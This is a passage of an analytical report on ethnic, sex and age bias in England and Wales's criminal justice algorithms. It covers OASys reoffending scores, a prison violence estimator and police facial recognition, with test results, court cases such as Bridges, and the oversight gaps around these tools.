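Durham police used HART for a few years in one force area, but courts, prisons and probation services across England and Wales use OASys scores, so a small error for one group can affect many decisions. In 2015 and 2024, government researchers published large tests comparing the scores' accuracy across groups. Both measured calibration (how close predicted reoffending rates were to recorded ones) and statistical discrimination (how well the scores ranked people by risk).

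### Ethnicity, sex and age in the 2015 analysis

The 2015 researchers used 92,514 assessments of people who started a community sentence or left prison between July 2004 and June 2006. They counted offences over two years, then allowed another year for cases to go through the courts. They tested the first versions of OVP, which predicts violence, and the OASys General reoffending Predictor (OGP), which predicts offences that are neither violent nor sexual. Statewatch explains that OGP builds on the OGRS score and adds answers from the OASys questionnaire about accommodation, drug misuse, attitudes and other subjects.

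Each gap in the table is the recorded rate minus the predicted rate, in percentage points. On the ranking scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Group | Non-violent: predicted | Non-violent: recorded | Non-violent: gap | Violent: gap | Non-violent: ranking | Violent: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 32.8% | 36.2% | +3.4 | −0.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Black | 40.6% | 42.8% | +2.2 | +0.3 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
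| Mixed | 47.9% | 47.6% | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| White | 44.1% | 41.5% | −2.6 | −1.1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Women | 39.5% | 35.8% | −3.7 | −0.3 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Men | 43.1% | 41.0% | −2.1 | −1.2 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Aged 18–19 | 51.5% | 51.6% | +0.1 | +1.7 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Aged 51 and over | 14.8% | 13.5% | −1.3 | −4.6 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

A positive gap means that more people reoffended, according to official records, than the tool had predicted. OGP predicted that 32.8% of Asian people would commit a non-violent offence, and 36.2% were recorded as doing so, so their scores were too low. Black people's scores were also too low, by 2.2 points, while white people's were too high by 2.6 points. Critics of risk tools usually worry about the opposite error, that a tool exaggerates the danger from minority ethnic people.

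The differences were largest among people with fairly low scores. Asian people who scored 21 to 25 out of 100 had a recorded rate 10.5 points above that of white people with similar scores. A black person's odds of a proven non-violent reoffence were 1.69 times a white person's at a score of 20, and 1.09 times at a score of 60. Where people lived does not seem to explain these differences, since adjusting for probation area did not meaningfully change them.

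OGP may have been less accurate for these groups because it left out something that affected their reoffending. It also ranked them less accurately, partly because scores in some groups were bunched together, and people with similar risks are hard to put in order. When the researchers adjusted for this, the ranking for Asian people was almost as good as for white people, but the figure for black people and people of mixed ethnicity was still only 0.77. The researchers also wondered whether cautious probation staff had scored minority ethnic people's dynamic factors too leniently. If so, some of the error came from human judgement rather than the formula.

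Alternatively, the police and courts may have caught a larger share of the Asian and black people who reoffended. In relative terms, the recorded rate was about 5% higher than predicted for black people and 6% lower for white people. If people with the same score reoffended equally often, black reoffenders would need to have been only about 12% more likely than white ones to be convicted or cautioned to produce this gap. For Asian reoffenders, the figure is about 17%. Officers now search black people at nearly four times the rate for white people, so differences of this size are easy to believe.

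Heavier policing would also have given black people longer criminal records before the study began. Those longer records would have raised their scores and narrowed the gap, so even a gap of zero would not have ruled out an effect of policing.

The results for violence give some support to the policing explanation. Records of violence depend less on police searches, and the same calculation gives differences of only about 5% for black people and 1% for Asian people. But OVP and OGP used different facts, so OVP may have been the better tool for these groups. The researchers acknowledged that they could not settle the question with OASys and police data alone.

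The researchers then tried building separate models for each ethnic group. For non-violent offences, none improved the ranking by more than 0.01. They concluded that the gaps were too small to justify using ethnicity as a risk factor, which they knew would be controversial. The practical consequences were probably limited, because the largest ethnic gaps were in predictions of non-violent reoffending. According to Craik and colleagues, no HMPPS process used those predictions by 2024.

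Age produced the largest error in the violence scores. OVP predicted that 13.3% of people aged 51 and over would commit a violent offence, but only 8.7% had one proven against them. Its developers had cut the maximum weight for age from 23 to 20 points out of 100, partly to make the score easier to use and partly to give changeable factors more influence. The 2015 data suggested a weight of 26. The cut made the score slightly less accurate, but it explains only part of the error.

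### How the predictors performed in 2024

Craik and colleagues followed 81,258 people who started supervision in the community in the second half of 2018, either on a community or suspended sentence or after leaving prison. They also followed everyone under supervision on 30 June 2018, to see how well the scores worked partway through a sentence. Both follow-ups lasted two years. The team chose these dates to avoid distortion from the pandemic, but both follow-ups ran past the start of the first lockdown in March 2020, which may have lowered the recorded rates a little.

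The team measured ranking with the C-index, which accounts for how soon people reoffend and allows for those who leave the follow-up early. If a man goes to prison for burglary after six months without violence, the C-index compares him with people who were violent in their first six months, but not with people who were violent later.

The calibration test was fairly easy to pass. A predictor counted as "well calibrated" if the recorded odds of reoffending were between about 0.8 and 1.25 times the predicted odds. A prediction of 50% would therefore pass if the recorded rate was between about 44% and 56%. A predictor also passed if the difference could be due to chance, which is harder to rule out in a small group. The indecent images predictor, for instance, counted as well calibrated for Asian, black and mixed-ethnicity men, none of whom had a proven offence of this kind during the follow-up.

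| Predictor | Who was scored | Predicted | Recorded | Verdict on calibration | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3: any reoffending | Everyone | 50.3% | 46.5% | Well calibrated | 0.736 |
| OVP1: violence | People with a full OASys assessment | 36.9% | 36.7% | Well calibrated | 0.709 |
| RSR: serious violence only, brief version | Everyone | 1.63% | 1.68% | Well calibrated | 0.761 |
| OSP/C: contact sexual offences | Men with a sexual offending history | 1.05% | 2.16% | Very large miscalibration | 0.676 |
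| OSP/I: indecent images | Men with a sexual offending history | 0.84% | 1.50% | Large miscalibration | 0.857 |
| RSR: all serious offences | Everyone | 1.76% | 2.19% | Small miscalibration | 0.752 |

Most of the scores therefore ranked people reasonably well. The results also provide some evidence that adding staff judgement to a score improves the ranking. Among people with a full assessment, the brief serious-violence score had a C-index of 0.737, while the extended version, which adds practitioners' ratings of dynamic factors, reached 0.751. The improvement was small but consistent with the results for other types of reoffending.

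OGRS3 predicted about 3,000 more reoffenders than there were. Its error was much larger for people who had already spent time in the community. Among those under supervision in June 2018, it overestimated reoffending in its high band by 17 percentage points because it did not account for the months a person had gone without offending. A practitioner who relied on the original score a year into someone's supervision would therefore have overestimated that person's risk. The Ministry of Justice had developed replacements that counted these months, but had not introduced them because of pressure on resources.

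### Serious reoffending by black people

The main report gives the overall results, and the technical appendix by Craik and colleagues breaks them down by group. The OVP1 column below covers only people with a full OASys assessment. Each gap is again the recorded rate minus the predicted rate, in percentage points.

| Group | OGRS3: gap | OVP1: gap | RSR: predicted | RSR: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
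| Asian | −3.6 | −1.1 | 1.33% | 1.87% |
| Black | −2.7 | −1.8 | 1.83% | 3.20% |
| Mixed | −3.7 | 0.0 | 2.20% | 3.88% |
| White | −3.9 | −0.1 | 1.88% | 2.19% |
| Women | −5.6 | +3.7 | 0.82% | 0.64% |
| Men | −3.6 | −0.8 | 1.90% | 2.43% |
| Aged 18–20 | −2.5 | −3.4 | 2.71% | 4.16% |

The scores for general reoffending were too high for every ethnic group, by similar amounts. The violence score was slightly too high for black people, and it ranked black people by risk less accurately than it ranked white people (0.68 against 0.71). For women, OVP1 underestimated how many would commit any violent offence, while RSR overestimated how many would commit a serious one.

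The most striking result is that RSR scores underestimated serious reoffending much more for black people than for white people. Among people with a full OASys assessment, the two groups had almost identical average scores, 2.24% for black people and 2.25% for white people, but 4.4% of the black people and 2.8% of the white people had a proven serious reoffence. Around 60 more black people had a proven serious reoffence than predicted, far too many to be due to chance.

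Judged by recorded outcomes, RSR understated the risk of serious violence from black people, and by a wider relative margin than OGP had. Heavier policing is a weaker explanation here than for OGP, because the police discover few murders or woundings by searching people. Unequal enforcement could still have contributed if detectives solved more cases in one group, or if prosecutors brought more serious charges for similar violence. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the score left out facts associated with serious violence that were more common among the black people in the study.

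Computer Weekly quotes Statewatch's argument that using police and ministry data will "reinforce and magnify" structural discrimination. The revalidation does not support a simple version of this argument, that black people get scores too high for their recorded reoffending. It cannot test the broader version, that the records themselves are unfair, because it uses those records to measure reoffending.

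Probation staff could not correct the RSR error even if they knew about it. A practitioner who raised a man's risk rating because he was black would probably be discriminating unlawfully. She could respond to something specific, such as threats from a gang, but she could not tell from a gap between groups which black men had scores that were too low. Only the developers could fix the error, by finding better inputs.

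The report's summary and conclusions discuss the sexual predictors and the small overall error in RSR. The larger errors for black and mixed-ethnicity people appear only in the detailed results, where readers could easily miss them. A year later, Setchi and colleagues cited the revalidation as showing that the serious-violence score continued to "perform well for both high and low risk individuals", which is a fair description of its average performance.

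Ethnicity was also missing for about 10% of the people. Only 28% of those with missing ethnicity reoffended, compared with 49% of white people, so they were not a random sample. If they came disproportionately from one ethnic group, that group's true reoffending rate would be lower than the table shows.

Neither government study published false positive or false negative rates by group. Readers can compare reoffending rates for black and white people with the same score, but not how often people in each group who did not reoffend were placed in the high band. The ministry could calculate the missing rates from the data it already had.

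### The sexual offending predictors

HMPPS introduced the two OSP scales in 2021. In the revalidation, the contact scale predicted that about 62 of 5,921 men with a sexual offending history would commit a further contact offence, but about 128 did. Reoffending still rose with each risk band, from 0.8% in the low band to 8.3% in the very high band, but the scale's C-index was 0.676, down from 0.763 in research published in 2021.

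The errors seemed even larger for some groups. The scale predicted a rate of 1.3% for black men, and the recorded rate was 4.0%, though that rate represents only about 15 men. The C-index for men of mixed ethnicity was 0.356, which is worse than guessing, but it depends on three reoffenders and is almost no evidence of how well the tool works.

OSP is designed not to score women or men without a sexual offending history. In the study, about 200 of these unscored people had a contact sexual offence proven against them, compared with 128 of the men with scores. Even perfect predictions for the men OSP scores would therefore have missed most of the people who went on to commit such an offence. The risk for any one unscored person was very low, about 0.3%, so it would have been hard to predict which of them would offend.

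The ministry looked for the cause in a companion study of changing patterns of offending by Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*. HMPPS set out the remedy in its policy response, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*. The old contact scale had treated online grooming the same way as rape and indecent assault. HMPPS moved grooming and other indirect contact offences against children to the images scale and recalculated both scales. The new scales were called OSP/DC, for direct contact, and OSP/IIC, for images and indirect contact.

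HMPPS planned to introduce the new scales within ten weeks of publishing the research on 1 February 2024. In the meantime, staff kept using the old scales. HMPPS argued that this was safe because the old scales still separated higher-risk men from lower-risk ones, and because staff managed people by risk band, not by percentage.

That is a good argument for the OSP bands, which depend mostly on ranking. It is less convincing for RSR, which added the OSP percentages to the violence score and used fixed thresholds. Suppose a man scored 1% for serious violence, 1.5% for contact offences and 0.2% for images. His RSR would have been 2.7%, in the lowest of the three bands that staff used, which ended just below 3%. If his real risk of a contact offence was twice the predicted figure, his total should have been 4.2%, and the miscalibration would have put him one band too low.

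### The Violence in Prisons Estimator

Much less evidence is public about the model that estimates how many violent incidents a prisoner will be involved in over the next year. HMPPS states that it evaluated the model for bias, and that it passed three tests:

- No protected characteristic except age directly affects the estimates.
- Two people of similar age with a similar history of violence get comparable estimates.
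- No proxies in the model lead to unjustifiable systematic disparities between groups.

The design almost guarantees the first two results, because the model uses only age, time in custody, and the number, rate and timing of recorded assaults. It cannot use ethnicity directly or distinguish between two prisoners with the same age and history. The third test is more demanding, but HMPPS does not explain how it measured disparities or what would have made one unjustifiable.

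A model could pass the first two tests and still be unfair. Suppose two 22-year-old prisoners each get into a scuffle, and officers record only one as an assault. The two men now have different records, so the model can give them different estimates. If officers were quicker to record assaults by black prisoners, the model's estimates for black prisoners would be too high, and neither test would detect it.

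HMPPS has published no results by ethnicity, sex, religion or disability. It gives no accuracy figures either, and says only that the model "significantly outperforms" a prisoner's past assault rate as a predictor. The lack of results for women is a particular concern because most of the prisoners in the data were presumably men, and the model does not use sex as an input. A woman therefore gets the same estimate as a man with the same age and history.

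HMPPS trained the model on data about people in prison in 2023 and tested it on data from 2019. This test can show whether the model works on different cases, but not whether it stays accurate as prisons change. The training data also excluded anyone who spent less than 95% of the following year in custody, though staff use the model's estimates for the whole prison population, including new arrivals. HMPPS says it evaluated this exclusion but does not give the result.

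Some design features should help staff use the estimate sensibly. The screen shows how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past violence, so an officer can see when a young man's estimate is high mainly because of his age. It also warns that the estimate may be unreliable when someone is new to custody. HMPPS reviews the model every 18 months but has not committed to publishing the reviews. Publication matters because the estimate helps determine the security category that the DCS suggests, and the DCS pilot was too small to show whether the system treated ethnic groups equally.

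### Who gets to test the tools

The seven people who wrote the revalidation all worked for the Ministry of Justice, which owns the predictors. One of them, Philip Howard, had written the papers that introduced OGRS3 and OVP1. Howard and three of his revalidation co-authors also wrote the companion study on sexual offending, with one other person. Setchi and colleagues thanked him for contributing to the methodology of their study of serious violence. The published evidence on these tools therefore comes largely from one small group of colleagues.

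The group has published unfavourable results, including the poor results for the contact scale and, in its technical appendix, the figures that reveal the error for black people. External reviewers checked the methodology and content, although the report doesn't name them. Setchi and colleagues argue that the ministry's continuous research and validation ensure the quality of its tools, and the changes to OSP show that this process can work.

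Publication can also be slow and selective. Until 2024, the ministry had published nothing on the development or validation of RSR, which probation staff had used since 2014. For seven of those years, the score helped determine whether the public probation service or a contracted company supervised someone. A person could have started and finished supervision shaped by RSR before anyone outside government could find out how accurate it was.

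Police Professional's *Behind the numbers* reports that for more than two decades the government has not let outside scientists use the data behind OASys to check how it works. Without the data, they cannot assess its accuracy or whether the decisions it influences reduce offending. They also cannot fill gaps in the ministry's own tests, such as the missing false positive rates, or check how the scores work for black women, whom the published tables count only as black people or as women.

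The revalidation report does not explain why access is so limited. The most likely reason is privacy, which is a serious concern. OASys records describe people's health, drug use and relationships as well as their crimes, and someone who knew the details of a notorious case might recognise the offender even without a name. This justifies controlling access but not refusing it, because researchers could work on the records in a secure facility, or send the ministry their code and receive only the totals.

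Research on another tool suggests that such testing is practical. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* describes an external validation of OxRec, a risk tool from Oxford, using linked prison and police data on 1,770 people. "External" means that the tool was tested on people whose data was not used to build it, and does not guarantee that the testers had no stake in it. OxRec ranked people by risk about as well as OVP1 had, scoring 0.71, but underestimated reoffending until the researchers updated it. At a threshold of 40%, it flagged 77% of those who reoffended within two years and 46% of those who did not.

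That study shows that a tool can need recalibrating before it is used on a new population, though it provides no evidence about OASys itself. The predictors that HMPPS introduced in early 2026 could also need recalibrating. Neither the ministry nor anyone else seems to have published a test of how they perform for different ethnic groups, so it is not publicly known whether the new serious reoffending score still underestimates the recorded rate for black people.

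## Facial recognition, where both safeguards have been tested

Tests of reoffending scores rely on police and court records, so they cannot fully separate how people behaved from how closely the police watched them. Facial recognition is easier to test. The software estimates whether two photographs show the same person, and researchers who took both photographs know the answer, so they can count its mistakes for each ethnic group without using arrest records. An officer can also compare the two faces or ask a suspect for identification, whereas nobody can check a forecast about the next two years when it is made. Human review and bias reduction should therefore work at least as well here as anywhere else in criminal justice.

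### From a camera to an officer's decision

The software finds a face in an image and converts its features into numbers. It compares these with the numbers for stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold, the software reports a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The manufacturer usually suggests a setting, but most systems let the police change it. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the faces match, and the same score can mean different things in two companies' products.

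In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or pole film passers-by, and the software compares their faces with a watchlist prepared for that deployment. Watchlists can include suspects, people wanted on warrants and missing people. When South Wales Police tried the technology, an officer compared the two images after each alert. If the officer agreed with the match, he or she could notify colleagues nearby, who might speak to, search or arrest the person. By late 2025, thirteen forces had used live facial recognition, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*.

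A retrospective search starts after a crime, with a still image from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. The police compare it with custody photographs, about 19 million of which are on the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. The software returns a list of candidates, and a trained operator looks for a match among them. The operator passes any likely match to an investigator, who must review it and look for other evidence before acting. Officially, the result is intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and never evidence.

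A false match harms different people in the two systems. In a live deployment, the police may stop a passer-by. In a retrospective search, they may suspect someone who was nowhere near the crime but whose photograph is on the database.

The officer's task is also difficult because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. If a burglar's photograph isn't in a database of 19 million, a search may still find a stranger who looks very like him. Psychologists have found that people tend to be worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups other than their own, so the human check could be weakest where the software makes most of its mistakes.

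### Why the human check was not enough in Bridges

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, near a busy shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The first time, the force was looking for more than 900 people. The software reported ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and officers took no action on one of those two. They made two arrests. Bridges challenged the force's use of the technology in court, with support from the civil liberties group Liberty. He lost in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*).

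Part of his case concerned the public sector equality duty. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. Parliament created the original race equality duty after the 1999 inquiry into the police investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. A public body must carry out the duty before it adopts a policy and for as long as the policy lasts. It must do so "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". It cannot delegate the duty, and it must obtain any relevant information it lacks.

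The lower court had thought there was "an air of unreality" about the equality complaint. Nobody had shown that this particular software was biased, and a "human failsafe" meant that at least two people, including a police officer, had to decide to act on a match before the police stopped anyone.

The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why the failsafe did not satisfy the duty. First, the duty governs how a public body makes a policy, so a check on individual results is not relevant to it. Second, people also make mistakes, especially about identity. Judges have to warn juries that a witness can be wrong about a face, particularly a stranger's. Third, Bridges complained that the force had not found out whether its software might be biased, and the human check did not help it find out.

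The judges said the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by relying on the lack of proof of bias. The duty is meant to make public bodies look for problems they don't yet know about.

The force had offered as evidence one officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people in both sets of alerts were "white north European", and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias. The court rejected this because he did not know who else had walked past the cameras. By his figures, about three of the false alerts involved people from other ethnic groups. If 100,000 people had passed the cameras, including 500 from those ethnic groups, the false alert rate for those groups would have been about three times the white rate. If 5,000 had come from those groups, it would have been less than a third of the white rate. The force couldn't know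 which was closer to the truth because it deleted the data of people who did not trigger an alert. Deletion protects privacy, but it means a force has to test for bias another way.

The manufacturer said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities, but it would not release the details for commercial reasons. The judges thought this refusal might be understandable, but said a force could not meet its own equality duty by relying on a supplier's assurances. They declared that South Wales Police had breached that duty. They also found that the force's use of the technology had interfered with privacy without a proper legal basis, and that its data protection assessment was inadequate.

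*Bridges* is a strong precedent for testing software for bias, but a weaker one for removing it. The court accepted that once a public body has properly considered the effects on equality, it can decide how much weight to give them. A force that tests its software, finds a bias and carries on using it could still comply with its equality duty.

### What the laboratory tests found

The National Physical Laboratory, a government-owned measurement institute, has run the most detailed British tests of facial recognition. In 2023 it published results for the live system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. It found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds the system falsely matched black people more often.

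The results for retrospective searches of the Police National Database were much worse. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec algorithm that the database used. Researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, black and white people of each sex. A photograph of the volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for the other 3,914, so any match in those 3,914 was false.

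Without a threshold, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the person isn't in the database. With a threshold, the false match rates differed greatly between groups.

| Person in the search image | False match at 0.70 | False match at 0.80 | False match at 0.85 | True match found at 0.80 | True match found at 0.90 |
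|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, one search in ten for a black woman who was not in the database returned a false match, compared with about one in 1,000 for a white woman. The figure for white women probably reflects a single false match, so the ratio of about 100 to one is unreliable, but chance cannot explain the difference between white people and the other two groups. At 0.90, there were no false matches.

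These errors put at risk the people whose custody photographs the software wrongly returns. They usually belong to the same group as the person in the search image, so each group's risk also depends on how often the police search for its members. The laboratory estimated this by setting each group's share of searches equal to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men accounted for about 7% of the arrests but 27% of the false top candidates. Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false top candidates, and white men for 69% and 29%. These estimates probably overstate the imbalance, because the test database had as many black women as white men, and the real one surely does not.

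In another respect, the test may have overstated the software's accuracy, because the volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, unlike those in much CCTV footage. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results cannot show how many false matches an operator would have rejected.

### How the police chose a threshold

The table applies the laboratory's published overall rates to 1,000 searches for people who are in the database and 1,000 for people who are not, to estimate the errors at each threshold.

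| Threshold | True matches missed | False matches returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 avoids 299 false matches and misses only eight more true ones. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 avoids two false matches and misses 55 more true ones. On these figures, a threshold of around 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise for most investigations. The police might accept a lower one to identify a body or find a missing child, since a false match in those cases is less likely to lead to an arrest.

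Some inequality remains at a higher threshold. At 0.90, the software missed 17% of the black men in the database and 1% of the Asian men. The police would therefore be less likely to find a black suspect or identify a missing black man with the software.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Their national council, the NPCC, ordered that the threshold be raised, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the increase the following month.

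At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. The loss to the police depends on how many of those 10,500 searches had found the right person. In the laboratory, even the increase from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of true matches, which suggests that most of the lost leads were false. But true matches from blurred CCTV get lower scores, so some useful leads probably disappeared too. The police could have settled the question by following up a sample of the lost leads, but they have published no results from such a check.

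The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that the software found the true match in over 99% of searches at the police's threshold. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The police were therefore probably using a threshold at which at least one in ten searches for black women not in the database would return a false match, even with good photographs.

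Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers. The public did not find out until December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, and called this "disappointing".

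When it published the results, the Home Office said that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It had bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. In the meantime, the Home Office relied on the human check, saying that the police were confident that existing training and practice protected the public from the bias.

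That is close to the argument that failed in *Bridges*, but here the Home Office had commissioned a proper test, as the Court of Appeal wanted, and police chiefs had considered the results before they lowered the threshold. A court might find that this was enough for the equality duty. The police would have more difficulty with a claim of indirect discrimination, because they would have to show that the lower threshold was a proportionate way to catch offenders. They would struggle to do that without knowing how many of the extra leads were correct.

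Essex Police paused live deployments over similar concerns, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). This is a better example of a bias safeguard working, because the finding changed what the police did.

### What officers caught and what they missed

The best published evidence on the human check in live deployments is from 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They could assess 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and decided to act on 26, but lost four of those people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

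Officers would have made more wrongful stops if they had acted on all 42 alerts, so reviewing them helped. But nearly two-thirds of the people stopped were not the person on the watchlist, even though an officer had looked at both faces and judged the match credible.

Live systems now produce far fewer false alerts. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts out of just over 2,000 in the year to September 2025, from more than three million faces, according to its annual report. In the South Wales figures from 2017 and 2018, 208 of 290 alerts were false. The forces and watchlists differ, but officers checked alerts in both cases, so most of the improvement must have come from better software and higher thresholds.

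Eight of the ten people wrongly matched in London were black. Even if 40% of the people scanned were black, which is probably an overestimate, chance alone would produce eight or more black people among ten wrong matches only about one time in 80. This justifies further investigation, but ten cases are too few to estimate the size of any bias.

Supporters of the technology point to arrests, and techUK reports that live deployments in London led to more than 1,300 between January 2024 and September 2025. Critics emphasise how many faces the police scan to make them. Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, estimated in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) that fewer than 0.1% of scans led to a correct identification and an arrest. Her estimate is a fair measure of how many uninvolved people the police scan, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because most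 people in a crowd are not wanted for anything.

One of the wrongful stops in London led to a court case. In 2024, the cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* says that officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints. He says they held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Brothers are hard for both software and officers to tell apart. In the laboratory's test, a pair of identical twins got scores typical of two photographs of the same person.

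The arrest of Alvi Choudhury is harder to excuse. On 7 January 2026, police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. They held him for more than nine hours and released him without charge. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had matched CCTV of the burglar with a photograph of Choudhury on the national database.

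Choudhury said the suspect was obviously younger and from a different Asian background. He told the BBC (*Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*) that officers had laughed about how little he looked like the suspect. If so, officers at the station noticed in minutes what earlier reviewers had missed or ignored. According to People of Color in Tech (2026), the force said an officer's visual assessment had also been a deciding factor in the arrest. The force apologised and denied that racial profiling had influenced the arrest.

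One case cannot prove that the algorithm's bias caused the mistake, although in laboratory tests Asian men had far more false matches than white men. The case does show that the human check can fail even when the two faces are, by the suspect's account, plainly different. An operator who has just seen the software's suggestion may also be subject to automation bias, so the operator's judgement is not fully independent of the software's. The arrest came a month after the Home Office expressed confidence in the safeguards. Two months earlier, NPCC documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

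The police inspectorate then found that the problem went beyond one force's mistake. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, says that some investigators did not know that matches were only intelligence. Some did not look for enough other evidence before acting, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Inspectors also found that users had submitted images that were blurred or contained several faces. The official rule requires a review of each match by two people and a search for supporting evidence, but it can't work as a safeguard if investigators don't know about it.

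Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the human check on the national database. The laboratory could run one with the photographs it already has, by giving operators lists of candidates without telling them which were correct. This would show how many false matches operators reject and whether they do so equally well for every ethnic group.

### The law in December 2026

No statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general common-law powers and must comply with data protection, human rights and equality law. Data that identifies someone by their face is sensitive, so police can process it without consent only if strictly necessary. The operator's review is also meant to keep a stop or an arrest from counting as a solely automated decision.

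After *Bridges*, Thompson and Carlo brought the next major challenge, arguing that the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy on live facial recognition was unlawful. The High Court rejected their claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Page explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the main question was whether the policy set out clearly enough how officers could use the technology. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the judges said the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". The ruling therefore supports the force's policy but does little to show whether its software is fair, and the duty to investigate bias remains.

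On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans for a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use the technology only when it was proportionate and they had reason to believe that wanted people might be in the area. Independent experts would have to test it for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using it, and ministers would issue a statutory code of practice.

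These rules were still proposals in late November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but was still waiting for the Police Reform Bill. He asked which safeguards the Act itself would contain, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The rules would apply in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Police Scotland searches the same national database, and ran 3,813 images through it in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

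The new retrospective algorithm, which the Home Office had expected to test in operation in early 2026, will be available to forces from 2027. The Home Office now describes it as "without bias". Earlier it said, more carefully, that the algorithm can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. In the laboratory, the old algorithm produced no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.90, although it still missed black people more often than white or Asian people. The police preferred a lower threshold that gave them more leads. The November announcement does not mention thresholds. Unless the law or the code controls them, a force could run software at a different setting from the one at which it passed its bias test.

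## Outside scrutiny of the tools

Police chiefs knew about the bias in the national facial recognition software for 15 months before the public did. During that time, nobody outside government knew to object to the threshold the police had chosen.

Several checks are meant to expose a tool's problems before or during its use, but the agency that wants the tool carries out most of them itself.

| Check | Who carries it out | Is it compulsory? | Who can stop the tool |
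|---|---|---|---|
| Equality impact assessment | The force or department | Considering equality is, but in England a written assessment is not | A court |
| Data protection impact assessment | The force or department | Yes, if the risk to people is likely to be high | The ICO or a court |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | The department writes a record, which the government publishes | For central government, as a matter of policy; police forces can volunteer | Nobody |
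| Police ethics committee | People whom the force or the police and crime commissioner appoints | No | The chief constable, who can also ignore the advice |
| ALGO-CARE and the Responsible AI Checklist for Policing | The force | No | The force |

### Impact assessments

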